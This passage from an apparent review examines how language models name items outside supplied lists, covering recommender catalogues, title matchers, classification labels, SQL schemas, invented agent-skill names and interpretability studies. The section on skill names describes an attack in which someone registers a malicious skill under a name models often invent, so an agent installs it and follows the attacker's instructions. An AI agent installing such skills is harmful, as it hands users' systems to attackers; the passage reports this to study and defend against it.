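The audit does not test the hypothesis directly. Ravikumar had no access to the training data and did not check which of the outside names were invented and which belonged to real toys missing from the Amazon data. If many were real, the models remembered toys better than a rate of 50% suggests.

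The choice of catalogue can greatly affect how many recommendations fall outside it, even when the products are of the same kind. In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 16.1% of GPT-4o's recommendations were outside a catalogue of computer games, 61.2% outside one of films and television, and 89.6% outside one of toys. Their toy catalogue had 49,985 entries, while Ravikumar's had 890,874, so a real toy was more likely to be missing from theirs.

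Poor memory is a less convincing explanation for the 61.2%, since Ravikumar's models almost always named films that were in MovieLens. Liao and colleagues' film catalogue came from Amazon and includes entries such as "55 Days at Peking VHS". A strict matcher would reject the film's ordinary title because it lacks "VHS". Liao and colleagues do not say how they matched titles, so how much of the 61.2% arose this way is unknown. Their main aim was to build a system that can write only catalogue titles, an approach that *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) also uses.

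### How the matcher changes the rate

A simple lookup can show whether a SNOMED CT code exists. Checking a product title requires a matcher that allows for different wording, and Ravikumar found that the choice of matcher could change the outside rate for toys more than tenfold.

To compare matchers, Ravikumar showed a human annotator a sample of the recommended titles, each alongside eight similar catalogue entries. The annotator marked which entry, if any, was the same item. This produced 201 usable labels, 78 of them for toys.

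Exact matching, even after converting accented letters to plain ones, recognised only about half of the titles that the annotator found in the catalogue. Models often write an alternative title or put "The" in a different place. For example, MovieLens lists one film as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)", so "Se7en" fails an exact match even though the film is in the catalogue.

The usual remedy is fuzzy matching, which accepts titles that are similar enough. A common version, the token-set rule, compares the words in two titles and counts them as a match if they score at least 90 out of 100. It gives a perfect score whenever all the words of one title appear in the other. A catalogue entry shortened to "Wooden Train" would therefore match "Wooden Train Station with Crane and Tunnel", even if no such product existed. A stricter version, the token-sort rule, avoids this mistake by accounting for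 the length of both titles, but it misses many alternative titles.

Ravikumar also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, giving it the same eight entries and asking which, if any, was the same item. From the published errors, one can work out the outside rate that each method would report for the same 78 toys:

| Method | Toys judged to be outside the catalogue | F1 on all 201 titles |
|---|---|---|
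| Human annotator | 52.6% | – |
| Exact matching | 94.9% | 0.656 |
| Token-sort rule | 89.7% | 0.755 |
| Token-set rule | 24.4% | 0.857 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 53.8% | 0.904 |
| Accepting every title | 0% | 0.782 |

Researchers usually run the token-set rule over the entire catalogue instead of eight entries, which gives it far more chances to find a false match. When Ravikumar did this, the rule matched 93.8% of the recommended toys to catalogue entries, while the annotator matched 48.9%. (The annotator's figure differs slightly from the one implied by the table, apparently because Ravikumar weighted it to represent all the recommendations.) The same answers would thus have an outside rate of about 6% by the rule and 51% by the annotator.

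The results also cast doubt on the 89.6% that Liao and colleagues found for toys. Two strict matchers marked 90 to 95% of the toys in Ravikumar's sample as missing from the catalogue, although nearly half were in it. The smaller catalogue could also explain Liao and colleagues' high figure, and one can't say which mattered more without knowing their matching rule.

#### Net bias

A matcher can wrongly accept a title that is outside the catalogue or wrongly reject one that is inside it. The first mistake lowers the outside rate and the second raises it, so they partly cancel out. Ravikumar chose between matchers by their net bias, which is the share of titles a matcher places in the catalogue minus the share the annotator places there.

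Of the 78 toys, the annotator found 37 in the catalogue and 41 outside it. The token-set rule wrongly accepted 27 of the 41 and wrongly rejected 5 of the 37:

(27 − 5) ÷ 78 = +28.2 percentage points

The Claude judge wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 9:

(8 − 9) ÷ 78 = −1.3 percentage points

The judge was wrong about 17 of the 78 toys (22%), yet its estimate of how often the model named toys outside the catalogue was almost right. It is therefore useful for estimating that rate, but unreliable for deciding whether a particular toy is for sale.

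The F1 score is a poor guide to the outside rate. Accepting every title scores 0.782, which is higher than the token-sort rule, but it would lead a researcher to conclude that the models never named an item outside the catalogue. The token-set rule also gets a good score, 0.857, but would more than halve the outside rate for toys.

In an earlier round of human labelling, Ravikumar showed the annotator only the catalogue entries that the matcher under test had returned. If the matcher missed the right entry, the annotator never saw it, so the matcher appeared to miss nothing. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search to find the entries, though part of it still relies on the same kind of similarity score as the fuzzy rules.

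One person assigned the final labels with the Claude judge's verdicts on screen, which could have biased the labels towards those verdicts. The annotator later relabelled 59 items without seeing the verdicts and gave the same answer for 94.9% of them, but some catalogue entries had also changed, so this does not rule out an influence. Claude was also one of the four models tested. As a judge, it had a net bias of about −4 points on both its own titles and the other models' titles, but the sample was too small to rule out favouritism.

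Nor was the judge the better instrument everywhere. On Yelp, its net bias was −7.5 points and the token-set rule's was +5.0.

Based on the human labels, Ravikumar estimates overall outside rates of 1.2% for films (range 0.6 to 7.2%), 11.0% for businesses (8.4 to 17.0%) and 51.1% for toys (41.5 to 60.7%). The ranges do not overlap, and the gap between films and toys is far too large for the matcher to have caused. On toys, Mistral's 49.3% and Llama's 53.6% differ by less than the measurement uncertainty, so they are not a sound basis for choosing between the two models.

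### Stated confidence as a warning signal

Ravikumar had each model rate its confidence in every recommendation from 0 to 100, to test whether a shop could filter out titles that are not in its catalogue by dropping the low-confidence ones.

The models' confidence ratings barely tracked the share of their titles that were in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across the 12 combinations of model and catalogue, while that share ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident about films, with average ratings of 78 to 86 when at least 97% of their titles were in the catalogue, and overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 points. Each model's ratings tended to stay at a similar level across the three catalogues, averaging about 73 for Claude and about 85 for Mistral.

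The wording of the question may be part of the cause, because it was about confidence in general. Ravikumar suggests that the models answered by rating how good the recommendation was. A model could then report high confidence in a wooden station for a child who likes trains, whether or not Amazon sells one.

#### Dropping the least confident titles

A rating that is too high on average can still be useful if items outside the catalogue get lower ratings than the rest. Suppose a model recommends 100 toys, 50 of them outside the catalogue. If a rating cutoff removes 20 outside toys and no others, the share outside the catalogue falls from 50% to 37.5%. If it removes ten outside toys and ten from the catalogue, the share stays at 50% and the shop has 20 fewer toys to show.

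For each catalogue, Ravikumar used a separate group of 100 users to set cutoffs meant to keep 80, 85, 90 or 95% of the titles that were in the catalogue. Applying these cutoffs to every model and catalogue gave 48 results. The outside rate fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and the median fall was 0.02 points. In 18 of the 48 cases, the outside rate rose among the remaining titles. With the strictest cutoff, Mistral's rate for toys went from 49.3% to 50.0%.

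The ratings therefore gave almost no indication of which titles were in the catalogue. Demir's pilot on legal holdings also found high stated confidence in wrong picks.

#### Asking about the catalogue

Ravikumar then changed the prompt so that it referred to membership of the catalogue. This test covered only Yelp and two of the models:

| Model | Average confidence, original and new prompt | Outside rate, original and new prompt |
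|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.4 to 85.6 | 12.9% to 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2 to 53.0 | 14.4% to 8.9% |

The outside rate fell for both models, and for Llama it fell about seven times as much as the largest drop any cutoff had produced. But the new prompt also changed which businesses the models recommended, so the fall does not show that they had become better at judging their own titles. They may have chosen safer ones. For example, a model could reduce its outside rate by naming a large restaurant chain in every city. The audit does not report whether the new recommendations suited the users as well as the old ones.

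With the new question, Llama's stated confidence rose as its titles improved, but its average was still about 13 points too low. Claude's stated confidence fell even though its titles improved, leaving it 38 points below the share of its titles that were in the catalogue. Ravikumar concludes that the wording affects confidence much more than it affects the outside rate. That is true for Claude but not for Llama, whose confidence and outside rate both changed by about ten or eleven points.

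#### Can a model flag its own outside names?

On this evidence, asking a model a general question about its confidence is nearly useless for finding names outside the catalogue. Asking about the catalogue itself might work better, but nobody has tested this fairly. A fair test would require fixing the list of recommendations first, then asking the model about each title and checking whether those outside the catalogue got lower ratings.

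The findings also bear on the claim that models name outside items mostly when they are uncertain. If that were true and the ratings reflected the uncertainty, dropping the lowest-rated titles should have removed many of the outside ones. It didn't, so at least one of the two assumptions is false for these models. We can't tell which from the audit, because Ravikumar recorded the confidence ratings the models gave and not the probabilities they assigned to the words of each title. A model could be uncertain how a toy's name continues and still rate the finished recommendation at 85.

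A shop can check more directly by looking up every recommended title in its own catalogue before showing it to a customer. But the lookup also needs a rule for matching titles. On Ravikumar's 78 toys, exact matching would have rejected nearly all of the 37 that the shop could sell, while the token-set rule would have accepted 27 of the 41 that it couldn't.

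## Class labels, database columns and software names: effects on a pipeline

In many automated systems, another program uses the model's answer before anyone reads it. If the answer contains a name that is not on the list, that program may stop with an error, which makes the failure visible. The program may instead discard the answer, or replace the name with a permitted one, and carry on. This can cause a silent failure, in which wrong or missing data looks normal.

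### Labels that are not on the list

To train topic models for eBay, Kasliwal and Singh had GPT-4o label the messages with topics from a written list of 112. They then fine-tuned three smaller models to reproduce those labels and counted how often the smaller models wrote a topic that was not on the list.

| Model size | Items with an unlisted label, out of 39,172 | Different unlisted labels | F1 (all topics weighted equally) |
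|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 42 (0.11%) | 22 | 0.45 |
| 4 billion | 54 (0.14%) | 17 | 0.49 |
| 8 billion | 100 (0.26%) | 29 | 0.54 |

The largest model was the most accurate and also wrote unlisted labels most often. All three rates are far too small to explain the low F1 scores, so most of the errors must have been wrong choices from the list or missing labels. The paper does not say whether the small models had the list in their prompts, so they may have learned the topics only from the training examples.

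Most of the unlisted labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue", "shipping-label" and "return-issue". In production, eBay's software either replaces a common unlisted label with the permitted one closest in meaning or discards it. Suppose the list contains "shipping-delay" and "shipping-damage", and a customer writes about a broken vase. If the model outputs "shipping-issue" and the software changes it to "shipping-delay", the database will contain a wrong label that the model did not output.

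A similarity threshold can prevent some of these conversions. In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, a 2026 paper on labelling personal information in web traffic, the software replaces an invalid label with the permitted label closest in meaning, but only if the two are similar enough. Otherwise, it discards the label or asks the model again. This would stop far-fetched replacements, but "shipping-issue" might be similar enough to both shipping topics to be replaced anyway.

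Conversion is safest when the outside name is another name for something on the list. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) examined 771 labels that were outside a standard set of 80 categories and were given to a program that finds objects in images. The program located the object 82 to 87% of the time when the label was a synonym or a more specific term for it, but only about 13% of the time when the label named something else, such as a shelf. The comparison was partly circular because how the labels were sorted depended on where the objects were in the images, but sorting them by wording alone gave nearly the same gap.

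Some invalid answers contain no outside name. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) had models sort security threats into the fixed set of STRIDE categories. The invalid answers included labels from outside the set, labels that contradicted the model's own explanation, answers that broke off early and answers made up only of symbols. A published rate of invalid answers may therefore be higher than the rate of answers that name an outside label.

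### How the scoring rule changes the result

Researchers who test a classifier have to decide how to score invalid answers. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how responsible or blameworthy a character was for a bad outcome, and permitted four answers: high, medium, low and no. They excluded the 1.51% of outputs in which their software could not find a permitted answer.

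Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds*, replaced each invalid answer with the most common class for the task. They replaced fewer than 1% of answers in tasks with two or three classes, but 13% in a task with five topics and longer labels, such as "fashion accessories".

The rule for scoring unlisted labels can change a model's accuracy by several points. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items, gives 950 of them a listed label, and gets 855 of those right. Its accuracy is 90% if the 50 items with unlisted labels are excluded and 85.5% if they are counted as wrong.

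| Treatment of the 50 outside labels | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 855 ÷ 950 | 90.0% |
| Count them as errors | 855 ÷ 1,000 | 85.5% |
| Reassign them to a class that is right for 20% of them | (855 + 10) ÷ 1,000 | 86.5% |

A second model that gives every item a listed label and gets 870 right scores 87.0% under all three rules. It scores lower than the first model if the researchers drop outside labels, and higher under the other two rules. For a business that needs a label on every item, counting outside labels as errors is the fairest rule. Reassignment tests the model and the fallback rule together, and the fallback rule relies on knowing which class is most common.

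Yu and colleagues' published figures include a real case of such a reversal. They tried four prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The last column below is the published accuracy on the responsibility questions multiplied by the share of valid answers.

| Prompt | Valid answers | Accuracy, invalid answers dropped | Accuracy, invalid answers counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
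| Reason step by step | 87.8% | 39.9% | 35.0% |
| Answer, then review | 86.3% | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Consider five factors from psychology | 91.9% | 38.1% | 35.0% |

All three longer prompts beat the direct one by the published measure, but do worse than it if invalid answers count as errors. The overall figure of 1.51% does not show this because most of the larger models almost always gave a valid answer. The published averages imply that another small model, Qwen2-1.5B, gave invalid answers about a third of the time when answering step by step on responsibility.

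Some of the answers counted as valid may not have been. The models had to put their final label in a box. If the software found no valid box, it used the last of the four label words to appear as a separate word in the output. One of those words is "no", so a reply that ended "there is no way to judge" would be recorded as a judgment of no responsibility.

### Bias in the class counts

People often use labels to measure things, such as the share of customers who complain about damaged parcels. Labels that are not on the list can distort these figures even when every other label is right.

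Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages (10%) are about damage, and a model gives 50 messages a label that is not on the list. If the 50 are spread evenly, five of them are about damage, and dropping all 50 leaves 95 out of 950, which is still 10%. But if damage messages are hard to classify and 40 of the 50 are about damage, dropping all 50 leaves 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Replacing the 50 labels with the most common class gives 60 out of 1,000, or 6.0%, and inflates the count for that class.

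The outside rate is 5% in both cases, and accuracy on the 950 remaining messages would be 100%, so neither figure shows whether the counts are biased. Researchers can check for bias by having people label the messages that received outside labels and comparing these messages with the rest. At eBay, many of the unlisted labels concerned shipping and returns. Only 100 items were affected, which could hardly change the count for a common topic but could matter for one with a few dozen messages.

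Checking labels against the list does not catch a permitted label that the model took from memory. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gives the example of labelling a person's occupation when the text does not mention it. The right label is "cannot_determine", but a model that recognises the name may answer "actor". That label is on the list and may be true of the person, but the text does not support it. The paper tests for this by giving models the same texts with either the names of public figures or matched but unfamiliar names. If models fill such gaps mainly for famous people, a study of how texts describe people will record more occupations for the famous than the texts contain.

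### Invented tables and columns

Databases check names more strictly. A database's schema lists its tables and columns, and the software rejects a query that refers to one that does not exist. An invented column therefore usually causes a visible failure.

In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, turn 500 business questions into queries for an Oracle database. The database has eight tables, covering subjects such as customers, orders and suppliers, and its column names have prefixes, as in O_ORDERDATE for the order date. When the model was not given the schema, 488 of the 500 queries (97.6%) failed to run. Of the 50 failures they examined, 41 used a table or column that did not exist, such as ORDERS_SUMMARY, seven attached a real column to the wrong table, and two used the syntax of a different database.

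The researchers then tried a handwritten description of the schema, and after that two versions of a system that reads the current schema from the database. This system uses keywords to choose the tables relevant to a question and puts their columns in the prompt. A checker compares the columns in the finished query with the schema. It adds missing prefixes itself and sends other invalid names back to the model with a list of valid ones.

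| Schema supplied | Failed to run | Ran but gave a wrong result | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 488 | 1 | 11 |
| Handwritten description | 25 | 165 | 310 |
| Live schema, first version | 25 | 183 | 292 |
| Live schema, final version | 13 | 174 | 313 |

With the final version, 13 queries (2.6%) still failed to run, and few of these failures involved invented names. Six misused Oracle's special terms for hierarchies, four had faulty logic in a nested query, and three used another database's notation. The checker also helped, since 37 of the 313 right answers had needed a correction.

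The handwritten description had already reduced the failures from 488 to 25, so most of the improvement came from supplying any schema. The first live version gave fewer right answers than the handwritten description because its keyword search sometimes left out a table that the query needed. Reading the schema live should help most when tables change, which this test did not cover. The database was also small, and the same researchers designed the keyword search and wrote the test questions.

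#### From visible to silent failure

Supplying the schema made the system much more useful, but it also made it harder to tell whether a query was right. Without the schema, 11 of the 12 queries that ran were right. With the final version, 313 of the 487 that ran were right (64%), so a user who trusted every query that ran would have received 174 wrong results instead of one.

Most of these 174 silent errors involved grouping or adding up the data in the wrong way. Mishra and colleagues had the right results, so they could tell the model when its result was wrong and let it try again, but this fixed none of the errors. Nearly all of them came from the harder questions, on which the model was right 40.7% of the time, compared with about 95% on the others.

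The database can also accept an outside name if the name is a value instead of a column. The test database stores its regions under names like "Region#2". A query for customers in "ASIA" uses a real column, so it runs, but it returns nothing. The user may conclude that the company has no customers in Asia.

Automatic repair carries a similar risk. The checker can replace an invalid column name with a real one that has the same ending. If a table contained both ORDER_DATE and SHIP_DATE, DATE would match either. If the checker chose the wrong one, the query would run and return misleading results when it should have failed.

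#### Real columns used wrongly

Newer models make silent errors too. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models the full schema of a retail database with 25 tables. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 50.5% of 99 questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 46.5%, and GPT-5.4 answered 45.5%.

The typical wrong query used real tables and columns and ran normally. One table recorded the stock of each product every day, and models often added up the daily figures, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. The data ended in 2009, but models took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today and found no sales.

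A short document explaining these conventions raised the accuracy of all three models to about 68%. The schema lists the columns but not how the company uses them, so a complete list of valid names could not have prevented these errors. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for recording such conventions. They used another instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers and did not count the silent failures.

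### Where query errors first appear

Some systems build a complicated query in steps, so a column invented in an early step could remain in the final query. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) looked for this by breaking 500 queries into series of simpler ones. They put the resulting 1,384 questions to five models. A program then compared the models' queries with the schema and with a reference query for each question, and flagged six kinds of error.

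One kind of error, "schema contradiction", covers references to tables and columns that do not exist, along with some notation errors. A model was more likely to make such an error in the final query if it had made one in an early step. Unnecessary clauses, such as an instruction to sort the results, were more likely than other errors to appear for the first time in the final query.

Most schema errors in final queries can still be new, even if an early error makes a later one six times as likely. Suppose 5% of the series contain an early schema error, and 60% of these also have one in the final query. If 10% of the remaining series develop one at the last step, then 3% of all final queries contain a repeated error and 9.5% contain a new one, about three times as many.

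In the basic test, the models could not see their earlier answers, so they cannot have copied errors from them. Perhaps the same confusing question or column name misled them at each step. When Moore and colleagues showed the models their earlier questions and answers, repeated errors generally became more likely and new ones less likely. The models may have reused their own mistakes, but the experiment does not establish this. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 38.3% without the earlier answers to 37.6% with them.

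The researchers suggest checking table and column names early, though they did not test whether this helps. They did not measure uncertainty, so the results do not show whether the models were unsure of the names they invented. GPT-4o-mini wrote the simpler questions, and nobody checked that each one matched its reference query, so some of the apparent errors may come from badly worded questions.

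### Names of agent skills

A database rejects an unknown column, but software registries accept new entries. Some registries list agent skills, which are instructions that teach an AI agent a particular task. The largest lists more than 1.7 million skills, so developers often ask an agent to recommend one.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 such requests to four models used directly and eight agents. They took 5,000 requests from online forums and built the other 10,000 from descriptions of real skills, so that a right answer existed for those. They counted a name as nonexistent only if they could not find it in the registries or on GitHub, a site where developers publish code.

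The share of unique names that did not exist ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. The table shows six of the 12 configurations.

| Configuration | Unique names given | Share that did not exist | Requests that received no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,602 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in the agent OpenClaw | 4,677 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,051 | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,039 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
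| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the agent Claude Code | 234 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Ministral-3 8B in the agent OpenCode | 4,830 | 62.0% | 81.8% |

The models did not have a complete list of skills, so these rates do not measure how often a model departs from a list in its prompt. The rates also count each name once, no matter how often a configuration recommended it. Claude Sonnet gave 2,982 nonexistent names when used directly and 81 in Claude Code, but its rate was only moderately lower in Claude Code.

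Caution is not a convincing main explanation for GPT-5.4-mini's low rate. Yuan and colleagues propose it because the model gave no name for about half the requests, but the same model in OpenClaw withheld names slightly more often and had a rate four times as high. A model's instructions and search tools also seem to matter.

Missing knowledge probably explains many of the invented names. Anthropic introduced the standard for agent skills in December 2025, after most of the models had finished training. When a right answer was available, an average of 29.4% of names across the configurations did not exist, compared with 43.1% for the forum questions, many of which had no suitable skill. The models gave these names even though they were told to leave the answer empty if they were unsure.

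Many of the 5,669 nonexistent skill names described the task, such as "file-system-operations". Others belonged to something real that is not a skill, such as "visual-studio-code", a code editor. Of the 5,669 names, 851 were the names of real Python or JavaScript packages.

#### Search and self-checking

All the configurations except Claude Opus could search the web and had instructions to do so before answering. Searching did not solve the problem, because a search for "file-system-operations" finds many pages about file systems, but these don't show that anyone has published a skill under that name.

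Asking the models to check the names did not work either. In a yes-or-no test of whether a skill existed, seven models rejected about 91% of the nonexistent names they had produced, but also 90% of the real ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on real and nonexistent names, was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a further test, four open models were asked to review their answers and remove any name they could not verify. The average share of nonexistent names fell from 40.8% to 33.2%, but the share of requests that received no name rose from 73.9% to 87.4%.

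Supplying ten real names worked much better. A search program found the ten skills closest to each request, and the model was instructed to recommend only from those. The share of nonexistent names fell to 3.2%, and the share of requests without a name fell slightly, to 68.0%. A real skill that was not among the ten still counted as valid.

Even with the short list, no model recommended the right skill for more than 16.0% of the requests that had one. The two weaker models improved, but the two stronger ones got worse. Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 16.5% to 10.0%, perhaps because the search often missed a skill that the model could have found without the list.

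### Why repeated names can be exploited

A nonexistent skill normally causes a visible failure because the agent finds nothing to install. But an attacker can publish a malicious skill under the invented name. The next user who receives that recommendation may install it, and the agent will then follow the attacker's instructions.

The attack depends on models inventing the same names again. Yuan and colleagues sent each of 500 requests ten times to seven configurations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented names for a request, the most common one appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. Registering 50 names would have covered 96% of its invented recommendations in this test. The open models typically repeated a name only once or twice. Some names also recurred across models, and six models independently invented "classification-model-builder".

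The researchers tested the route by publishing a harmless skill on GitHub under that name. Claude Code recommended it in response to the original request. When they told the agent to install it, the agent found their skill and installed it. They did not test a malicious skill or measure how often real users would install one.

Filters that look for misspelt versions of popular names would miss most of these attacks. Only 9.3% of the invented names were close enough to a real skill's name for such a filter to catch, and the median invented name was six single-character edits away from the nearest real one. Accepting a name only if two configurations both produced it would have removed 92.8% of the invented names, but also more than half of the real ones.

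Yuan and colleagues recommend that agents look up every name in a trusted index and refuse any they cannot find. This would stop an agent from recommending a skill that does not exist, but once an attacker has registered the name, a lookup in an open registry will succeed. The index's operators would therefore have to check who published each skill and what it contains, or reserve the names that models often invent so that nobody can register them.

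## Evidence from inside the models

The measurements so far concern what models write, but researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it writes. This could help explain outside names, because a slip in copying a listed name should look different inside the model from recalling a famous name from training. No published study appears to trace how a model given a list in its prompt comes to write an outside name, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

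### What researchers measure

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long row of numbers, called an activation, and every layer adds something to it:

new activation = old activation + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one, and gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query. A feed-forward network processes each token separately, so it can't bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt. Researchers often treat attention as the route for information from the prompt and feed-forward networks as the main store of information learned in training, though this division is rough because both do other things too.

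The model's calculation does not mark where a token came from. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) points out that the prompt enters the model as one flat sequence, and that only attention picks out the relevant parts. A list of permitted genes therefore has no special status beyond the weight that the attention heads give it.

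Four methods recur in this research:

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict something from the activations | The information is present |
| Ablation | Switch off part of the model | The model needs that part for the task |
| Patching | Replace part of one calculation with the same part from another prompt | That part carries what differs between the prompts |
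| Steering | Add a chosen pattern to the activations | The pattern can change the answer |

A probe finds only correlations. Suppose a model names genes that are not on its list mostly when the patient is a child, and a probe predicts these errors. The probe may only be detecting that the prompt mentions a child. To show that an activation causes the error, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

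### How a model copies a name from a list

The study closest to a closed-list task is *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B short lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. Certain attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers called filter heads, gave most of their weight to the item that fitted the question.

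To test whether these heads determine which item the model picks, the researchers saved the heads' queries at the end of a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a second prompt, which had a different list and asked for a vehicle. In 86% of the tests, the model then ranked the fruit in the second list above every other listed item. Queries from an equal number of random heads never had this effect. The researchers also tried switching heads off on questions that the model had answered correctly. Switching off 79 filter heads, fewer than 2% of the total, cut accuracy to 22.5%, while switching off 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

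A second experiment tested the keys. The researchers inserted the fruit query as before, but also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then favoured the unrelated item in 78% of tests. The model therefore matches a query that encodes what to look for against keys that encode what each item is.

Filter heads select an item, but the model still has to spell it. Earlier research had found "induction heads", which look for a previous occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Applied to the gene example, the whole process would run roughly as follows:

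1. At the end of the prompt, filter heads match the patient's symptoms against the listed genes and give most weight to KMT2D.
2. This raises the logit of the first token, K, and the model writes it.
3. Induction heads find the earlier K in the list and raise the token that followed it, MT. The same happens for 2 and D.

Nobody has checked these steps on gene symbols, and the first may work less well on them. Inserted queries worked about as well for people's professions as for kinds of object (84%), but less well for the countries of landmarks (58%) and people's nationalities (50%). These tasks require the model to recall a fact about each item, as matching genes to symptoms does.

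The order of the prompt also matters. When the question came before the list, the model seemed to mark each item as a match or not while reading it, then look up these marks at the end. Replacing the items' activations with neutral ones removed the marks and reduced accuracy to 46%. When the list came first, accuracy after the same replacement was still 96%. If a gene prompt describes the patient before listing the candidates, the model may therefore rely more on such marks than on filter heads.

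*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model that writes the letters of matching panels in an image. The mechanism for choosing a panel was much harder to locate than the one for reading out its letter. Patching in the outputs of the model's "gaze heads" from another run made it write the other run's letter every time. But zeroing up to 64 of the heads that seemed most involved in choosing the next panel left the letter unchanged in 87 to 99% of cases, because the choice was spread over many heads. If language models work similarly, a model that has selected the wrong gene could still copy that gene's name correctly.

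These experiments explain how a model can keep to a list, but not why it sometimes names an item that isn't on it. Sen Sharma and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the right item outranked the other listed items, even if an unlisted word ranked higher still. Their ablation figures also don't distinguish between choosing the wrong listed item and naming an unlisted one. Checking what the model wrote in the 77.5% of cases that went wrong would be an easy way to find out whether a model without working filter heads answers from memory instead.

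### How memory can supply another name

A model's memory can supply several related names at once. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) had models list the members of 37 well-defined sets, such as the states of Germany, from memory. In Gemma 3 12B, they converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Early layers reflected all the members of a set about equally, while later layers increasingly reflected a conventional order, such as alphabetical. The model then selected the next name.

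This evidence is observational, but it suggests one way a model could name items outside the list even when it is not uncertain. Suppose a prompt lists nine of Germany's 16 states and asks the model to rank them by population. The model would also recall the other seven, and each would fit the topic. In a similar test, the researchers asked the opposite question. They gave the model nine random states and asked for the rest, and it tended to leave out Bremen.

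#### The 2024 account

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied what happens when memory and prompt compete. Their model, Llama 2 7B, answered questions and summarised news from supplied documents, and human annotators had marked which responses contained unsupported statements. The researchers computed two scores for each response:

- **External context.** For each attention head, they took the document tokens to which it gave the most weight and measured how similar their activations were to that of the token being written.
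- **Parametric knowledge.** For each feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the probabilities of the next token.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads that differed most tended to be "copying heads", which pass on the tokens they attend to. In hallucinated responses, the feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the probabilities more than in truthful ones. Sun and colleagues concluded that hallucination occurs when stored knowledge outweighs what the model has copied. In most cases the heads had attended to the right passage, but the model lost the information later in the calculation.

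The researchers then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward networks. These changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other parts of the model did. This shows that truthful answers depend on these parts, but the researchers measured only truthful text, so the test doesn't show that the same parts produced the original hallucinations.

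In a better test, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward networks whenever the scores indicated a problem. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. This supports a causal role for these components, but the test changed both at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

#### A challenge from citations

*InterpDetect* (2025) later used this account as the starting point for another hallucination detector. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) disputed it in *FACTUM*, where they found that the feed-forward networks were more active when the model was right.

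In one experiment, two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, wrote reports from up to 15 numbered documents and cited one after each statement. A citation counted as hallucinated if the cited document did not support the statement. In both models, correct citations came with larger feed-forward updates than hallucinated ones. The researchers suggest that memory was confirming what the model had read.

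The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different measures and different tasks. Sun and colleagues measured how much a feed-forward network changes the model's next-token prediction, while Dassen and colleagues measured the overall size of the network's update. A large update may barely change the prediction. When the task is to choose a document number, a feed-forward network may help in ways that have little to do with remembered facts.

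Even so, the 2024 scores did not transfer well. Dassen and colleagues recalculated them for the larger model's citations and trained three kinds of classifier on them. The best reached an AUROC of 61%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct case, so guessing would get 50%. The team's own scores reached 74%, but at the chosen threshold two thirds of the citations flagged as errors were correct.

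Dassen and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their claim that larger models also combine reading and memory differently from smaller ones. In the larger model, two of the three classifiers showed the same pattern as in the smaller one, with the two parts agreeing more when the citation was correct. Only the third showed the reverse. They also did not intervene on the models, so their findings are all correlations.

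Given the dispute, strong activity in the feed-forward networks is not a reliable sign of a name from outside a closed list. The numbered documents were a short list, and citing the wrong one meant choosing the wrong item from that list. Memory may therefore help a model choose correctly among listed items in one case and make it more likely to name an unlisted item in another.

### Signals of whether a name is familiar

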